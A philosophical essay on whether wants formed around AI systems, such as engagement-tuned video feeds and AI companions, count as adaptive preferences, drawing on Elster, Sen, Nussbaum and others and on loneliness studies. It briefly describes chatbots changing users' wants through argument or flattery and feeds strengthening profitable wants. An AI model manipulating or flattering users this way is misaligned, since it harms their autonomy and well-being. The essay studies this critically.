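# Are desires cultivated by AI adaptive preferences?

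## The problem the concept was made to solve

An adaptive preference is a want that has adjusted to a lack of options. The usual example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers and economists took up the idea in the 1980s to deal with a problem in measuring welfare. Poor and oppressed people often say that they are content, so anyone who measures welfare by whether people have what they want must conclude that these people are doing well. AI systems now choose things for their users, talk with them and tailor things to them, which raises the question of whether the wants that form around these systems are adaptive too.

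A woman whose parents kept her out of school no longer wants an education, and says that books are not for people like her. A man comes home each evening and wants his feed, a stream of videos that a company's software has tuned to him over several years. Both would say that they have what they want. We seem to learn little from her answer, given how she came to it. We may be suspicious of his too, but it isn't obvious that anyone has taken anything from him, and what he wants is in endless supply. To decide whether to class his desire with hers, we need to know what problem the concept of adaptive preferences was made to solve.

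### Welfare as getting what one prefers

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. The economist Paul Samuelson championed the view that preferring and acting are the same thing, so whatever a person picks reveals what she prefers. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, objects that no one can say what an action reveals without interpreting it, which requires looking beyond the act to the aims behind it. The economists Gary Becker and Amartya Sen instead treat preferences as psychological states that, combined with beliefs, explain choices. On their view, a person's ranking can differ from what she clicks on, from what she enjoys and from what she would endorse on reflection, which matters a good deal for both the woman and the man.

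In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) describes an action as the outcome of a choice within constraints. On the orthodox view, circumstances determine the feasible set, the options a person can actually choose from, and she chooses the one she ranks highest. Her ranking doesn't depend on the constraints. Elster is concerned with cases where the constraints also influence the ranking.

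Such cases are a problem for the view that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, use "welfarism" for the general view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on welfare, satisfaction or people getting what they prefer. A utilitarian adds that one should sum these amounts and choose the action that leads to the largest total. John Harsanyi, an economist in the utilitarian tradition, held that a person's own wants can be the only ultimate criterion of what is good for her. Nussbaum rejects welfarism but grants that it comes from respect for people and a reluctance to impose on them. Sen and Williams object that once a utilitarian has recorded how much utility a person has, he has no further direct interest in her, and she matters as a single petrol tank matters to a study of national fuel consumption.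 He therefore discards other information about her, including how she came to have her wants.

### The fox and the grapes

Elster's title chapter opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable, in which a starving fox sees ripe grapes at the top of a trellis and wants to eat them. When he cannot reach them, he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine asks whether this wasn't better than complaining.

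Suppose that the grapes are worth 10 units of utility to the fox before he gives up, and that going without is worth 0. Once he has given up, the grapes are worth 0 to him too. A utilitarian deciding whether to let him into the vineyard adds up what everyone stands to gain and counts the fox's gain as zero. If a bird likes grapes even slightly, the total is higher when the bird is fed and the fox is shut out. The arithmetic is correct, but the fox's gain is zero only because he was convinced that he would never get the grapes, so it can hardly be the reason for keeping them from him.

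Elster asks utilitarians why want satisfaction should be "the criterion of justice and social choice" when the wants may come from a process that pre-empts the choice. *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982) had already put this question to every variety of utilitarian, whether they judge acts or rules, use total or average satisfaction, and measure satisfaction or only rank it. Changing how satisfaction is measured or added up does not fix a problem with the wants themselves. Richard Holton, in a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, separates two problems. If wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy wants would give no guidance. It also seems wrong that satisfying the adapted want is good enough, since the fox in the fable would have been better off with the grapes.

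Utilitarians can reply that they would correct a person's factual mistakes before counting her wants. A fox who believes that the grapes are sour could learn otherwise by tasting one. But Holton points out that the fox might simply have stopped wanting the grapes, in which case he has made no mistake to correct. Harsanyi went further and proposed to count only "true" preferences, those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Nussbaum answers that the proposal depends on what that state of mind includes. If it requires freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth, the theory may give the right verdicts, but it does so because Harsanyi has brought in a view of how people ought to live, and he can no longer claim to rely on wants alone.

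One could also defend La Fontaine's fox for giving up a desire he couldn't satisfy. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Alexandra Zinke observes that we can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing it to fit the facts, and argues that aiming to change the preference sometimes seems morally right. This is hard to dispute when nobody can change the facts, but much harder to accept when people lack food or fair pay that somebody could provide.

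### People who come to terms with deprivation

Sen came to the problem from the study of poverty. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) considers three things economists have meant by utility: pleasure, the fulfilment of desire, and choice. To show the limits of pleasure as a measure of well-being, he describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen grants that this satisfaction is worth something, but denies that it is all there is to living well. He finds desire little better as a measure, because downtrodden people "come to lack the courage to desire" what others desire with easy confidence, and the absence of a desire may reflect only an absence of hope. Choice is a poor guide to people's own well-being because they also choose things for the sake of a football team or a great aunt,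 and comparing two people's choices does not show which of them is better off.

Sen's argument about desire bears most directly on adaptation. He claims that comparing the strength of two people's desires is biased against those who have learned to ask for little, not that such comparisons are impossible. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, published as *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen 1999), he adds that a destitute person who adjusts her desires to what is feasible helps to fulfil them, but her success "would not make her deprivation go away."

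One piece of evidence for adaptation is a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta a year after the Bengal famine of 1943. The respondents included many widows and widowers. Among the widowers, 45.6% rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent", although widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. Nussbaum reports that Sen takes the survey to show that people who quietly accept a bad fate express less dissatisfaction. The survey is a good example of worse-off people complaining less, but it is weaker evidence about what they want, because the widows were rating their health and not ranking options. It is unclear how common adaptation is. Ingrid Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, thinks it is real but quotes the development scholar David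 Clark's judgement that the evidence gives it "only limited support".

Nussbaum's best-known case, which concerns wants more directly, is that of Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her own bodily integrity. But Jayamma neither complained about the wages nor spent time yearning for another arrangement, because she knew that this was how things were and would be. A welfarist who took her acceptance at face value would have to say that the wages should stay as they were.

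Jayamma's silence alone would not prove much. A worker who keeps quiet because she would lose her job for protesting has few feasible options but ordinary wants. Robeyns, following the philosopher Serene Khader, warns against mistaking a constraint for a state of mind. But Nussbaum also reports that Jayamma did not think the division of labour at the kiln was bad and had no sense of being wronged. If that is right, the lack of better options had affected her view of what was worth wanting.

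### What Sen and Nussbaum count instead

If satisfaction is an unreliable measure, something has to replace it. Sen proposes looking at the life people can lead with the help of their goods, rather than at the goods themselves. In his example, one man is richer than another and eats more, but is more undernourished because he has a parasitic disease and a high metabolic rate. The richer man does not have the higher standard of living. Sen uses the term "capabilities" for real opportunities to do or be something valuable, such as being well nourished, being educated or having friends. Opportunities that exist only on paper do not count. Nussbaum points out in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that where custom discourages women from studying, it will usually take more resources to make women literate than men, so equal spending may leave them with unequal capabilities.

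Measuring capabilities is attractive because a person's capabilities don't change just because their wants do. The fox could not eat the grapes before he called them sour, and he cannot afterwards. Jayamma's acceptance of her situation does not affect whether she could earn a man's wage for a man's work. Sen has declined to say which capabilities a just society must secure. Nussbaum, in *Feminism and International Development*, proposes a definite list, with a threshold for each item below which no citizen should fall. She still gives desire some weight, because she thinks respect for people requires it, but she does not treat it as decisive.

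### Three jobs for one concept

Writers who call a preference adaptive may be doing any of three things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The most modest use of the concept is to discount contentment as evidence of welfare. If a woman without schooling has adapted to her situation, she would be satisfied whether or not she had enough, so her satisfaction cannot show that she does. It does not follow that she is badly off, which would have to be shown by independent evidence, such as her health, her income or what she is able to do.

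A writer may also use the concept to point to an injustice, treating the want as evidence of what somebody did or failed to do. Becker argued that when teachers and employers believe a group is less productive, its members may invest too little in their own education, which makes the belief come true. Robeyns describes an analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study in which Tania Burchardt looked at sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. Burchardt concluded that such a systematic influence is itself an injustice. In the fable, the fox's contentment is not evidence about his need for food, but no one wronged him by growing the grapes out of his reach. Using the concept to identify injustice requires a theory of what people are owed, which the fable does not contain.

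The concept's most contentious use is to support public action that people have not asked for. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme raised their awareness, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor, and when Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they told her, "We are cleaner now." Critics of such programmes ask who the organisers are to tell women what to want. Nussbaum replies that the state should provide the capability and leave its use to the person, as when it opens a school but does not force anyone to attend. She also notes that the women would not choose to go back. Robeyns identifies a gap in the reply about capabilities. A woman who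 has adapted may turn down schooling when it is offered, and an official who respects her choice will take her refusal for a free one. Later approval is not enough to justify a programme either. Nussbaum remarks that some videos give poor women confidence but others could teach them to hide in the house all day, and that we call only the confidence progress because we already hold a view about what is valuable.

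So contentment may be poor evidence even when no one has done wrong, and outsiders may do better not to intervene even when someone clearly has. Wants that an AI system has created or strengthened by selecting, conversing or tailoring, whether or not anyone intended it, might also call for one of these responses without the others. These wants arise in different ways. Some people grow attached to an AI companion when they lack human company. Others, like the man with his evening videos, want what comes next in a feed whose operator selects items to raise clicks, viewing time or return visits. Chatbots can change what a person wants by argument or flattery. A system may also offer someone so many options that suit her existing taste that she never thinks of others.

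## What makes a preference adaptive

Whether the man's desire for his evening feed is adaptive, like the woman's lack of interest in books, depends on what makes a preference adaptive. Philosophers have given three kinds of answer. On formation accounts, it depends on how the preference arose. On content accounts, it depends on whether what the person wants is compatible with a decent life, and on injustice accounts, on the conditions in which the person came to want it. All three give us a reason not to take the woman's word that she has had enough schooling, but they are much less likely to agree about the man.

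### How the want arose

Elster's 1982 essay gives a formation account, describing adaptation as a causal process that takes place "behind my back". Someone who wants many things he cannot have feels a tension that is hard to live with, and something like a drive relieves it by reducing his wants to what he can get. He does not decide on this and may never notice it. Elster likens the process to what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance. So an adaptive preference requires a lack of options, or at least a belief that one lacks them, and a process the person does not control. The fox's preference counts as adaptive because the preference does not have to be bad for the person who has it, and nobody has to have wronged him.

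The same ranking can come about in different ways, so we cannot recognise an adaptive preference just by looking at it. Elster proposes some indirect tests. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it and knows that he is free not to, then necessity cannot have shaped his want. The man can switch off his feed whenever he likes, so he seems to pass. But passing rules out only adaptation, and Elster allows that other "disreputable psychic mechanisms" may be at work. He also thinks the test suits questions about freedom better than questions about welfare, because people can nearly always refrain from consuming something. For welfare, he says only that adaptation is less likely the more options a person has and the further his wants go beyond them. Even when someone has many options, we may suspect adaptation if he thinks the best of them is the best there could be. By that standard,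 we may suspect it in a man who has an endless feed and wants nothing better, though he may simply be lucky.

Elster tentatively adds a formal condition. Suppose a person's feasible set changes from S1 to S2. If her preferences are autonomous, she should not strictly prefer x to y under S1 and y to x under S2, for any options x and y. She may become indifferent between two options, or stop being indifferent, but her ranking should not flip. When the fox gives up on the grapes, he has no reason to change his mind about whether raspberries are better than strawberries. In another example, a free civilian would rather be a civilian than a concentration camp prisoner, and a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, where he can no longer be a civilian, he might come to rank being a guard first, being a civilian second and being a prisoner last, which violates the condition. If he had instead become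 indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with Stoic self-mastery.

The economist Philippe Mongin (1991) points out in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* that these tests can conflict. Elster imagines that the Industrial Revolution released British workers from adaptation. Before it, they preferred the life they had. Afterwards, they preferred industrial life to the old one but wanted a better share of its benefits than they were getting. The best option they could conceive of was now out of reach, which suggests autonomy. Yet they had reversed their ranking of the old life and the new, which the formal condition forbids. Elster approves of the change even if it left the workers less satisfied, because he thinks a gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction.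 So on his account, an adaptive preference may well make someone happier and still be objectionable.

### Other ways for wants to change

Elster distinguishes adaptation from wishful thinking and character planning. An employee who fails to get a promotion may tell herself that the job was not worth having, which is adaptation. If she tells herself that her superiors fear her ability, that is wishful thinking, because she has misread the situation without changing her wants. She could also recognise why she is frustrated and learn to enjoy the leisure that her less prestigious job leaves her. This is character planning, the deliberate shaping of one's wants to fit what one can have, which Elster associates with the Stoics, the Buddhists and Spinoza. He observes that planners tend to upgrade what they have, whereas people who adapt usually downgrade what they lack and often overshoot, becoming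 meeker than their situation requires. These are only tendencies, so to be sure which has happened we would have to know how the want formed.

A person with a counteradaptive preference wants something more because he does not have it. Elster's example is someone who prefers London when he lives in Paris and Paris when he lives in London. Mongin objects that this person can move to either city wherever he lives, so his feasible set never changes. His preference depends on where he lives, not on which options are available to him, and the proverb about greener grass on the other side of the fence is a better example. Elster is concerned with preferences that adapt to the available options, whereas the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker calls preferences adaptive when people come to favour whatever they now have.

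Elster borrows von Weizsäcker's case of a man obsessed with novelty. The man owns half a unit of one good and one and a half units of another, and he accepts any exchange that gives him more of whichever good he has less of. He goes from (1/2, 3/2) to (3/4, 1/2), then to (1/4, 3/4) and (3/8, 1/4). Each step looks like an improvement to him, but his total has fallen from 2 units to 5/8, and it will keep falling. Losing the obsession would make him both freer and better off. For this reason, Elster finds counteradaptive preferences like this one less troublesome for ethics than adaptive preferences, whose loss can make a person freer but less content.

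In precommitment, a person restricts his own options to protect a preference he already has. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot follow the sirens, and some couples marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. In adaptation, by contrast, the restriction comes first and shapes the preference. Precommitment can lead to adaptation. For example, a couple may marry because they want to stay together, and being married may later become the cause of that desire.

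Learning is harder to tell from adaptation. Elster discusses a case from Sen in which a farm labourer is reluctant to move to the city for better pay but might come to prefer living there. He might have learned what the city has to offer, or grown used to it and resigned himself. Elster says we could tell by sending him back, because a preference due to habituation and resignation would then reverse, while one due to learning would not reverse merely because he had moved. The difference affects how much weight we should give to what he wants. If he knows both lives, his preference is better informed than that of someone who knows only one. If he would come to prefer whichever place he lived in, his preference gives us no reason to choose either place for him.

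Elster holds, with reservations, that adaptive change is reversible and learning is not. Further learning can undo what one has learned. An irreversible change also need not come from learning, because addiction is irreversible in some cases. A smoker's craving for cigarettes after a year without them does not show that he understands them better than other people do. Elster says little else about addiction in the essay, except that the pursuit of material goods can at some point become one. Habit is also hard to classify. Mongin, summarising the book version, lists it with learning among the irreversible changes, but the 1982 essay puts habituation with resignation among the reversible ones.

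Giving people back their options is therefore a useful but imperfect test of whether a preference is adaptive. Elster notes that when a person's options change, they may be freed from adaptation or may adapt again. In his example, the labourer moves to the city and comes to favour the mechanised kinds of farming he used to rank last. This looks like a new adaptation, since city life has taught him nothing about farming. To tell the difference, we would have to restore the options, see whether the want changes, and then withdraw them again to see whether the new want survives. Few researchers could do this, and it would often be cruel.

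Evidence from ordinary life is more ambiguous. *The American Soldier*, a study published in 1949, found more frustration about promotion in the services where soldiers had a better chance of it. This finding fits two explanations. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotion had raised soldiers' hopes too high. Elster suggests that soldiers had stopped wanting promotion where it was rare, and that better chances brought the desire back.

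### Manipulation by other people

The political theorist Steven Lukes asked whether the supreme exercise of power might be to give other people the desires one wants them to have. Elster treats this as manipulation and distinguishes it from adaptation, which is endogenous, meaning it comes from within the person. He keeps the distinction even when contented subjects are very convenient for their rulers. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne, he argues that rulers can produce this acceptance by the way they behave, but only if they are not deliberately trying to. He holds that the subjects are content because they need to escape constant frustration, which they would find intolerable, and not because their contentment benefits the rulers. Elster condemns deliberate manipulation of wants out of hand for violating autonomy, but he does not call the resulting wants adaptive preferences.

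Engagement optimization fits neither description well. A feed that brings the man back each evening works on him from outside, so Elster would not class its effect as adaptation. But nobody at the company need have intended him to want these particular videos. The benefit to the company still helps explain the want, in a way that Elster thought rare in social life. As Mongin reconstructs his position, biologists can explain an organ by its benefits because natural selection connects the two, but social scientists cannot explain institutions this way because they have no equally general mechanism. Software that keeps showing people whatever has brought them back is such a mechanism on a small scale. It can strengthen a want because the want is profitable, without anyone planning it.

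### Explanations that have to stay hidden

Elster also has to distinguish adaptation from character planning. The planner and the fox both adjust their wants to a shortage of options, but Elster objects only to what happens to the fox. The philosopher Ben Colburn argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) that Elster never clearly explains the difference. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster says that adaptation is purely causal, that it takes place behind the person's back, and that it results from drives, whereas planning involves "meta-preferences" (preferences about what to prefer). Colburn considers each of these as a criterion and rejects all three.

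He argues that causation cannot distinguish adaptive preferences from character planning, because character planning has causes too. A more plausible difference is that adaptive preferences form unconsciously, but this criterion is too broad. Most people do not consciously cultivate their desire for food or sleep, and it is implausible that eating and sleeping threaten their autonomy.

Colburn spends longest on the contrast between drives and meta-preferences, since it would let Elster use Gerald Dworkin's influential theory of autonomy. Dworkin takes autonomy to be the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order ones. Colburn objects with a case from Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient desires. If the higher-order desire wins and she unconsciously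 suppresses the other, the result counts as character planning under this criterion. Yet she may want to be obedient only because a chauvinistic society offers so little to independent women, in which case the higher-order desire is itself adaptive. Conversely, a person who is always hungry may consciously cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. This is clearly character planning, although her motive is an ordinary desire to eat.

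Elster also lacks an account of why adaptation is bad. He says it undermines autonomy, but he defines autonomous desires only as those that remain once we remove the ones produced by adaptation and similar mechanisms. Colburn instead defines autonomy positively, as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. A person decides for herself only if she would endorse her values on reflection, whether or not she ever reflects, and that reflection would be independent. Covert influence destroys independence. A preference is under covert influence when its explanation is necessarily hidden from the person, meaning it would no longer be the right explanation if she knew of it. On this view, adaptation is always covert and character planning never is. Colburn does not claim that the absence of covert influence is enough to make a preference independent.

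Colburn takes his main illustration from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and in the interval people want ice cream. They probably think they want it because it is good. If a woman in the audience then learns about the frames, she may still want ice cream, but Crisp and Colburn say the explanation of her desire has to change. She may find her own reasons for wanting ice cream, and these now explain her desire. Or she may disown the desire, and it becomes an unwanted craving. The frames can explain her preference only while she sincerely holds it and doesn't know about them. So a desire that survives the discovery may still have been covertly influenced.

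But she might instead agree that the frames caused her desire and buy an ice cream anyway. The frames would no longer be hidden, but they would still explain her desire, which she is happy to have. If most people reacted like this, the influence would have been hidden without needing to be hidden to work, so Colburn's definition would not cover it. Similarly, the man may know that software picks the videos in his feed to keep him watching. If the feed works just as well on people who know this, it is not covert in Colburn's sense, even if none of them could describe the details.

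The fable of the fox gives a similar reason to doubt that adaptation is always covert. Colburn says that the fox could not go on thinking the grapes sour if he realised that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. That seems right for a fox who believes the grapes are sour. Holton's fox has no such belief and simply stopped wanting them. He could find out that he stopped because the trellis was too high, accept this, and still not want any. Colburn must either deny that this fox has an adaptive preference or concede that adaptation is not always covert. The sociologist Tore Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, goes further and maintains, against Elster, that adaptation is compatible with being autonomous and rational.

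Colburn mentions a mixed case. Someone who has failed to change his own wants might ask a person skilled at changing them covertly to do it for him. He makes the decision openly, but the techniques have to stay hidden from him. A user who asks a chatbot to talk her into liking exercise, and does not want to know how, is in much the same position.

### What the person wants

Content accounts judge a preference by what it is for, so they can be applied without knowing why the fox stopped wanting the grapes. Nussbaum thinks there is something wrong with a preference to put up with abuse, and that it should not have the same role in social policy as a preference to protect one's bodily integrity. She thinks the same about a person's failure to see herself as a bearer of rights, equal in worth to other citizens. Her standard is a list of capabilities, and a preference is suspect when it involves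 accepting the lack of something on that list.

Serene Khader gives a more explicit definition, which the philosopher Ann Cudd quotes in her review of Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Khader calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it under conditions that do not promote basic flourishing, and we believe she might be persuaded to change it by examining her values and experiencing better conditions. Khader rejects Elster's view that such preferences are irrational or unconscious, and her definition does not require that people downgrade what they cannot have. She also declines to say that the bad conditions cause the preference, because that would make the people who have it look like mere victims.

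This last condition resembles Elster's reversal test, but Khader uses it for a different purpose. Elster wants to know whether the labourer learned something from experience. Khader assumes that people generally want to flourish, so she expects them to give up a preference that conflicts with flourishing once they have better conditions and a chance to think about it. If a woman takes up schooling when a school opens and never returns to her earlier preference, Khader would count that earlier preference as adaptive. Elster would still want to know whether she had escaped adaptation or had learned from experience that school was worthwhile.

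In a later chapter, *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader explains that she avoids the language of autonomy because she thinks defining adaptive preferences as deficits of autonomy makes us especially likely to discount what deprived people tell us about their own lives. Cudd replies in her review that this is a moral and practical reason for tact, but that it cannot show that the preferences are autonomous. Cudd's reply seems fair, since telling someone that her wants are not really her own may be unhelpful even if it is true.

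The harder problem for a content account is to say what flourishing is without condemning everyone who lives differently. Khader uses a vague and minimal conception, which outsiders are to work out with the people they hope to help. She warns outsiders against some common mistakes, such as treating a trade-off as a preference. A woman who risks HIV infection rather than anger her husband does not prefer unprotected sex; she accepts that danger to keep her income and physical safety. Another mistake is to confuse an unfamiliar way of flourishing with an absence of flourishing. This second warning applies to anyone who finds it sad that a stranger confides in a chatbot. The practice may be harmful, but the fact that it seems strange to us is not evidence of harm.

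Khader says that when a preference is both adaptive and rational, we should change the conditions and leave the preference alone. Cudd wonders why we should call such a preference adaptive at all, if nothing is wrong with it and the person has merely chosen as well as she could from bad options. She cites her longer discussion of the point in *Oppression by Choice* (1994).

### The conditions in which she came to want it

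Cudd starts from oppression. Its victims, she says, get used to their circumstances and even come to prefer them. They then act in ways that keep those circumstances going, and it seems cruel to take away what they say they prefer. She recommends asking how such preferences harm others by reinforcing oppression, which a welfare economist studying the woman without schooling would not ask. Even if the woman is right that books would have done nothing for her, her attitude may help to keep her daughters out of school.

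Other writers combine injustice with one of the other criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes adaptive preference formation as a process in which people's preferences unconsciously adjust to oppressive social conditions. The philosopher David Enoch proposes that adaptive preferences are non-autonomous when they result from oppression or injustice, though he does not think that every adaptive preference is defective. He compares them to the consent of a man who lets a robber take his wallet, and even hands it over enthusiastically. The robber gains no right to the wallet, because the force of consent depends on the circumstances in which someone gives it. By this test, a farmer who stops wanting a green garden has a non-autonomous preference if the cause is a neighbour diverting the stream, but not if it is years of drought.

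On an injustice account, a person with adaptive preferences need not be irrational. Jessica Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, suggests that a preference can be adaptive in that it is an unreliable guide to what the person is owed. Jayamma may have been sensible not to yearn for a man's wages, since yearning would not have raised hers, but her acceptance of lower pay is not evidence that her employer paid her fairly.

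### Five marks

These accounts describe five features that a case may have or lack. The person's options are restricted, or she thinks they are. She devalues what is out of reach. The preference forms covertly, either in Colburn's strict sense or at least without her noticing. Having the preference makes her life worse. The conditions in which she formed it are unjust. This list is the report's own, and none of these philosophers offers it as a definition. The table shows which features four of these philosophers treat as essential.

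| Account | Restricted options | Devaluing | Covert formation | Worse life | Unjust conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Essential | Usual | Essential, in the looser sense | Not needed | Not needed |
| Colburn | Essential | Not needed | Essential, in the strict sense | Not needed | Not needed |
| Khader | Essential, as conditions that do not promote flourishing | Not needed | Not needed | Essential | Not needed |
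| Cudd | Essential, as part of oppression | Not needed | Not needed | Usual | Essential |

Both formation accounts imply that the man's desire for his feed is not adaptive if he could easily have spent the evening on something else. On Elster's account, it is closer to manipulation or addiction, unless he has simply learned what he likes. But Colburn's reason for objecting to adaptation does not depend on a shortage of options. If the feed works only on people who do not see how it works, the man is in the same position as the woman in the cinema, and his desire is not independent, for the same reason that the fox's is not.

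For Khader, the answer depends largely on what the viewer gives up to spend his evenings on videos. Watching for an hour is hardly inconsistent with basic flourishing, but giving up sleep and friends to watch may be. Even then, she would ask what his life was like when the habit formed and whether he would drop it if things improved. Cudd would look for oppression. If the viewer works two badly paid jobs and is too tired in the evening for anything but videos, his desire might be adaptive even if the feed were harmless, and the main complaint would be about the jobs.

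A different user might show more of the marks. A woman who uses a wheelchair might live in a town where she cannot get into most places where people meet, and come to prefer an AI companion to friends. Her options are restricted, probably unjustly. If she now says that people are more trouble than they are worth, she sounds much like the fox, though she may also be right about the people she has met. Elster would ask how she came to think so, and Khader would ask whether she would still think so if the town built ramps. Neither could tell from her remark alone whether the companion was making her life worse.

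## AI companions as substitutes for missing human company

Ruth, the woman who uses a wheelchair, resembles the fox more closely than the man with his feed does, because she lacked company before she had an AI system to talk to. She wanted friends but could not get into most of the places where people in her town meet, so she started using an AI companion, an app that simulates a continuing friendship or romance. A year later she says that people are not worth the trouble. Whether this is sour grapes depends on how she came to say it.

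### Second best, contentment or sour grapes

Ruth may have settled for second best. She would still rather have friends, and she means only that, given the steps and the buses, an evening out is more trouble than it is worth. Her lack of options has changed what she does but not how she ranks friends and companions. A utilitarian who asked her the right question would learn that she has a lot to gain from a friend, so Elster's problem does not arise. Many users seem to be in this position. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), nearly all the participants who used Replika, a popular companion app, said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed, although many thought it a mistake to set the two against each other.

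She may instead have taught herself to be content. Suppose she expected few visitors for some years, decided to stop dwelling on it, and set out to enjoy the conversations she could have. This is character planning, and she can explain it. She thinks better of the companion without thinking worse of people, so we would expect her to say that she manages well on her own, not that people are more trouble than they are worth.

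Or she may have stopped valuing friendship without noticing why. After enough failed attempts to meet people, wanting friends became painful, and she gradually stopped wanting them. If asked, she says that people are selfish and doesn't mention the failed attempts or the pain. Only this version has the same structure as the fable of the fox and the grapes. A utilitarian would now say that she would gain nothing from a friend, just as the fox would gain nothing from the grapes, but this is only because the town shut her out.

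*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of posts in a Reddit community, quotes a user who compares choosing an AI over a human partner to choosing filet mignon over a hot dog found on the ground. Another user still sees friends but is no longer attracted to anyone, and says that "it really isn't worth the risk of being hurt". These remarks don't establish whether either user's preference is adaptive. The first user was answering critics who had asked how a reasonable woman could stoop to AI, and people overstate things when they defend themselves. The second may have learned something from bad relationships rather than adjusted their desires to the options they had.

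Other users want friends as much as before but find them harder to approach. Some participants in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) wanted to get back in touch with people but felt overwhelmed by the effort, compared with turning to a chatbot that is always available. Talayeh Aledavood, quoted on this research in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, thinks that companions make human relationships seem to take more effort. If Ruth now finds human company harder to seek but still wants it as much, she has only settled for second best, though the companion is one of the things keeping her from it.

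An AI companion can also draw someone away from people already in her life. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reported that talking to an AI companion had made her less keen to talk to her boyfriend. Since she already had a boyfriend, the lack of one cannot explain this change. To call Ruth's preference sour grapes, we would have to know that she values friendship less than she used to and that she does so because she could not get it.

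### Whether the shortage comes first

Some evidence suggests that people turn to chatbots because they lack company. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa* describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for company, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection. More use did predict more loneliness on a separate measure, a single question about emotional isolation. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about both results.

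But many users are not in Ruth's position. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform on which people talk to invented characters, and found that 59.4% were in a romantic relationship. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the size of a person's social network was among the predictors of loneliness, but the amount of use did not directly predict it. So a companion may fill a gap for some people and add to a full life for others, and only the first group could have sour grapes about human company.

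### Loneliness and time with other people

The largest experiment points towards harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness*, asked a randomly chosen half of a sample of French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 12,365 people took part. Those who talked to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the others, and they ate more dinners alone, although on average they found the conversations pleasant. The effects may be small, since the researchers planned a sample big enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. They also studied the general population, which includes people with families, so we may not learn much about Ruth from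 the harm they found.

Zhang and colleagues followed actual users for longer. They surveyed 439 of their participants again after about a year and found that those who used chatbots more intensively at that point spent less time with other people in person. Users one standard deviation higher in intensity were 0.17 standard deviations lower in time with people, and each standard deviation less of that time went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a tiny loss of well-being through lost company, roughly 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers think that chatbots displace people, but they measured time with people only in the second survey, so it is equally possible that users lost touch with others first and then turned to the chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original participants had also dropped out.

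*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment in which people who spent more time with a chatbot each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. The same doubt applies here, because someone who is becoming lonelier may well talk to a chatbot for longer.

Smaller experiments have found less harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. They found no overall difference in loneliness or social health after 21 days. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a one-sentence diary.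 Only those who texted another student became less lonely, though the chatbot improved students' mood more than the diary did.

The best evidence of benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), which found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study lasting a week, people felt less lonely after each use. These findings are compatible with the French results, because a conversation may make someone less lonely for the evening but also less likely to ring a friend, and after a month the second effect may outweigh the first.

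### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

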